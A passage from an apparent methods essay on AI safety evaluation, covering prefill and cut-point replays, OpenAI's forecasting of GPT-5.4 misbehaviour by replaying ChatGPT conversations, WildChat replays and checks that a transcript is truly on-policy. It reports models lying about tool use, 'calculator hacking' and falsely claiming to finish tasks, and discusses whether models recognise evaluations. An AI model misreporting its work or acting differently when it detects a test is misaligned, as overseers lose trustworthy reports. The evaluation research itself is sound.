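The tester can instead cut one of A's transcripts at several points and have B continue to the end from each. When the cut is at the start, B writes everything, so its rate is r(B, B), or 10% in the invented example. When the cut is just before the final step, B writes only that step, so its rate is r(B, A), or 3%. The cuts in between show which part of the history changes the rate. If B's rate is 9% when it starts a quarter of the way through and 4% when it starts halfway, then what B does in the second quarter accounts for 5 of the 7 percentage points between r(B, B) and r(B, A).

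As a simple control, the tester can have A continue its own transcripts from the same cuts. If the tester chose the cuts without regard to how the transcripts ended, A's rate should average 2% from every cut, because rewriting part of a text with the model that wrote it doesn't change how often each ending occurs. A rate that drifts away from 2% means something in the replay differs from the original run.

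*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* combined cuts with a neutral history in a test of five models on tasks where the user reveals the instructions a piece at a time. It replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's recorded messages, and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received all the instructions at once. They replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. That percentage alone doesn't show how much editing helped, because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly and made about six attempts at each, so some would have improved on any rerun.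 They also replayed a subset of conversations with Qwen3-14B without edits, and editing helped more than replaying.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a larger effect in tests of three models on 48 tasks. In 34 of the 144 model-task pairs, the model succeeded only without its earlier replies in the history, and in 5 it succeeded only with them. Keeping the replies therefore lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points. A neutral history can make a checkpoint look better than it will be for users, whose conversations contain its earlier replies.

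Recorded user messages can stop making sense once a checkpoint's replies differ from the recorded ones, as Li and colleagues found with fixed questions. This limits how early a tester can cut the recorded conversation and still use its user messages. After an earlier cut, the tester may need a simulated user.

### Replaying real conversations

Before a release, a developer has many real conversations with the current model and none with its successor. OpenAI uses the existing conversations to forecast how the successor will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They cut off each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had the candidate model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of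 misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools.

The old model wrote all the earlier replies in these conversations, and the users were responding to those replies, so the forecast is r(B, A). In the invented example, the developer would predict 3%, but users would experience 10%.

The real forecasts did better than that. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Using a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly gave the correct direction in 7 of the same 13. But the replays' predictions of GPT-5.4's exact rates were no better on average than assuming the rates hadn't changed since GPT-5.2.

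To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran part of a crossed design, replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. The model and the software are the same in both replays, so any difference between the results comes from the histories. If GPT-5.4's replay on its own conversations differs from its actual behaviour, that difference comes from the replay itself.

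The largest errors were mostly of the second kind. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had looked something up. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the sampling software differed from the version ChatGPT used. They have since corrected this. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

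So it mattered fairly little here that GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies. But the two models are closely related, and the graders looked only at the next reply, so GPT-5.4 had no chance to get into a bad situation over several turns. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials. They also caution against assuming that the method would still work after a large jump in capabilities. To complete the design, they would need GPT-5.2's replies on GPT-5.4's conversations, which would show whether the new histories also make the old model behave worse.

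Histories can also change while the model stays the same. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A developer comparing two checkpoints on real conversations should use conversations from the same weeks for both, or the comparison will include changes in what people were asking.

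Replays of real conversations are also less recognizable as evaluations than constructed tests are. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 99% to 100% of standard tests. However, GPT-5.2 was replayed on its own conversations, so these results don't show how a new model would react to several turns written by an old one.

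Agents are harder to replay because their histories also contain the results of commands and searches. A new model may run a command that the old one never tried, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model generate the missing results for internal coding sessions. When it had no other information, another model mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of side-by-side comparisons. When the generating model had access to the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

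Researchers outside the company can't use its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the replies. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models to predict rates of misbehaviour, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. For six kinds of misbehaviour tied to agentic work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

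WildChat is a weaker test of borrowed replies than it seems. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, so their histories contained at most one earlier reply. WildChat also differs from current use in its topics and users, so its errors don't show how much it matters who wrote the replies.

WildChat is useful for comparing models from different companies because none of the current models wrote its replies. Sheahan and Carroll used it to compare 15 models from four companies. It isn't perfectly neutral, because older OpenAI models wrote the replies, and newer OpenAI models may be closer to that style than other companies' models are.

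### When a model's own text stops being its own

The calculator-hacking error shows that a test can be unfaithful even when it uses a model's own conversations. Software can change the context the model wrote in without changing any visible words, and the text is then no longer on-policy.

A change in tokenisation is the easiest to miss. A model might generate "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy". If the tester saves only the text, the tokeniser may later encode the word as a single token. The history then contains a token the model didn't generate, which can shift all the model's later predictions. Saving the token IDs along with the text prevents this.

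The chat template also matters, and its effect can differ between checkpoints. Asvin G. and Lindsey ran OLMo-3's own answers through each of its checkpoints under the assistant marker, under the user marker and with no markers. After the first stage of training, the model was more certain on its own text than on other models' text under the assistant marker, but less certain on its own text in the other two formats. After the second stage, it was more certain on its own text in all three. A tester who left out the template would therefore credit the second stage with an advantage that already appeared under the assistant marker after the first.

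The system prompt matters too, as the answers in a pirate's or detective's voice showed.

Some chat systems delete a model's reasoning before the next turn. If the deployed system does this, a tester who wants to predict later turns should delete it too, because that is the history the model will have. But deleting the reasoning spoils a measurement of how likely the answer was, because the model wrote the answer with that reasoning in its context. Without it, an ordinary answer can look surprising.

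Sampling settings also affect a model's entropy on its own text, so a tester should use the same settings for both checkpoints. When Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama's base model continue web pages, its entropy stayed roughly level through the text at the normal temperature but fell at lower temperatures.

Evaluation software can also add things, such as the hidden tags that Wang and colleagues found in reloaded messages.

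A tester can catch most of these changes by recording the probability of each token as the model writes it, then running the saved transcript through the same model by teacher forcing and comparing the probabilities. They should match apart from tiny rounding differences, and the first token where they don't shows where the history changed.

If nobody recorded the probabilities, a rougher check is to compare the average log loss with the average entropy. The two should be equal for text that the model sampled at temperature 1 with no tokens discarded. A clear gap means that the text or its context has changed, or that the sampling settings were different. A match doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because another writer's text could match by chance.

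### Matching the history to the question

A developer who can make only one measurement should usually run the new checkpoint on its own histories, under the settings that users will have, because that comes closest to what they will experience. If that isn't possible before release, replaying the old model on its own conversations shows how far the replay software can be trusted, since the old model's real rates are already known. For other questions, other histories are better:

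| Question | Histories to use | What to report | Control to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| How will the new checkpoint behave in deployment? | Its own; before release, recent conversations with the old checkpoint | The rate of misbehaviour, and who wrote the earlier replies | The old checkpoint replayed on its own conversations, against its known rate |
| Do the two checkpoints respond differently to identical situations? | The same histories for both, from each checkpoint and a neutral source | Every cell of the crossed table, with its error | Each checkpoint continuing its own transcripts from several cuts |
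| How badly could the new checkpoint behave in the worst case? | Rare situations that an evaluator writes, identical for both checkpoints | The rate once the situation has arisen and, where possible, the chance of reaching it unaided | Harmless insertions of the same kind, and versions rewritten in each checkpoint's style |
| What did training change internally? | The same tokens for both, from each checkpoint and a neutral source | Differences in activations or predictions for each source separately, with KL in both directions | A checkpoint with the same amount of unrelated training |
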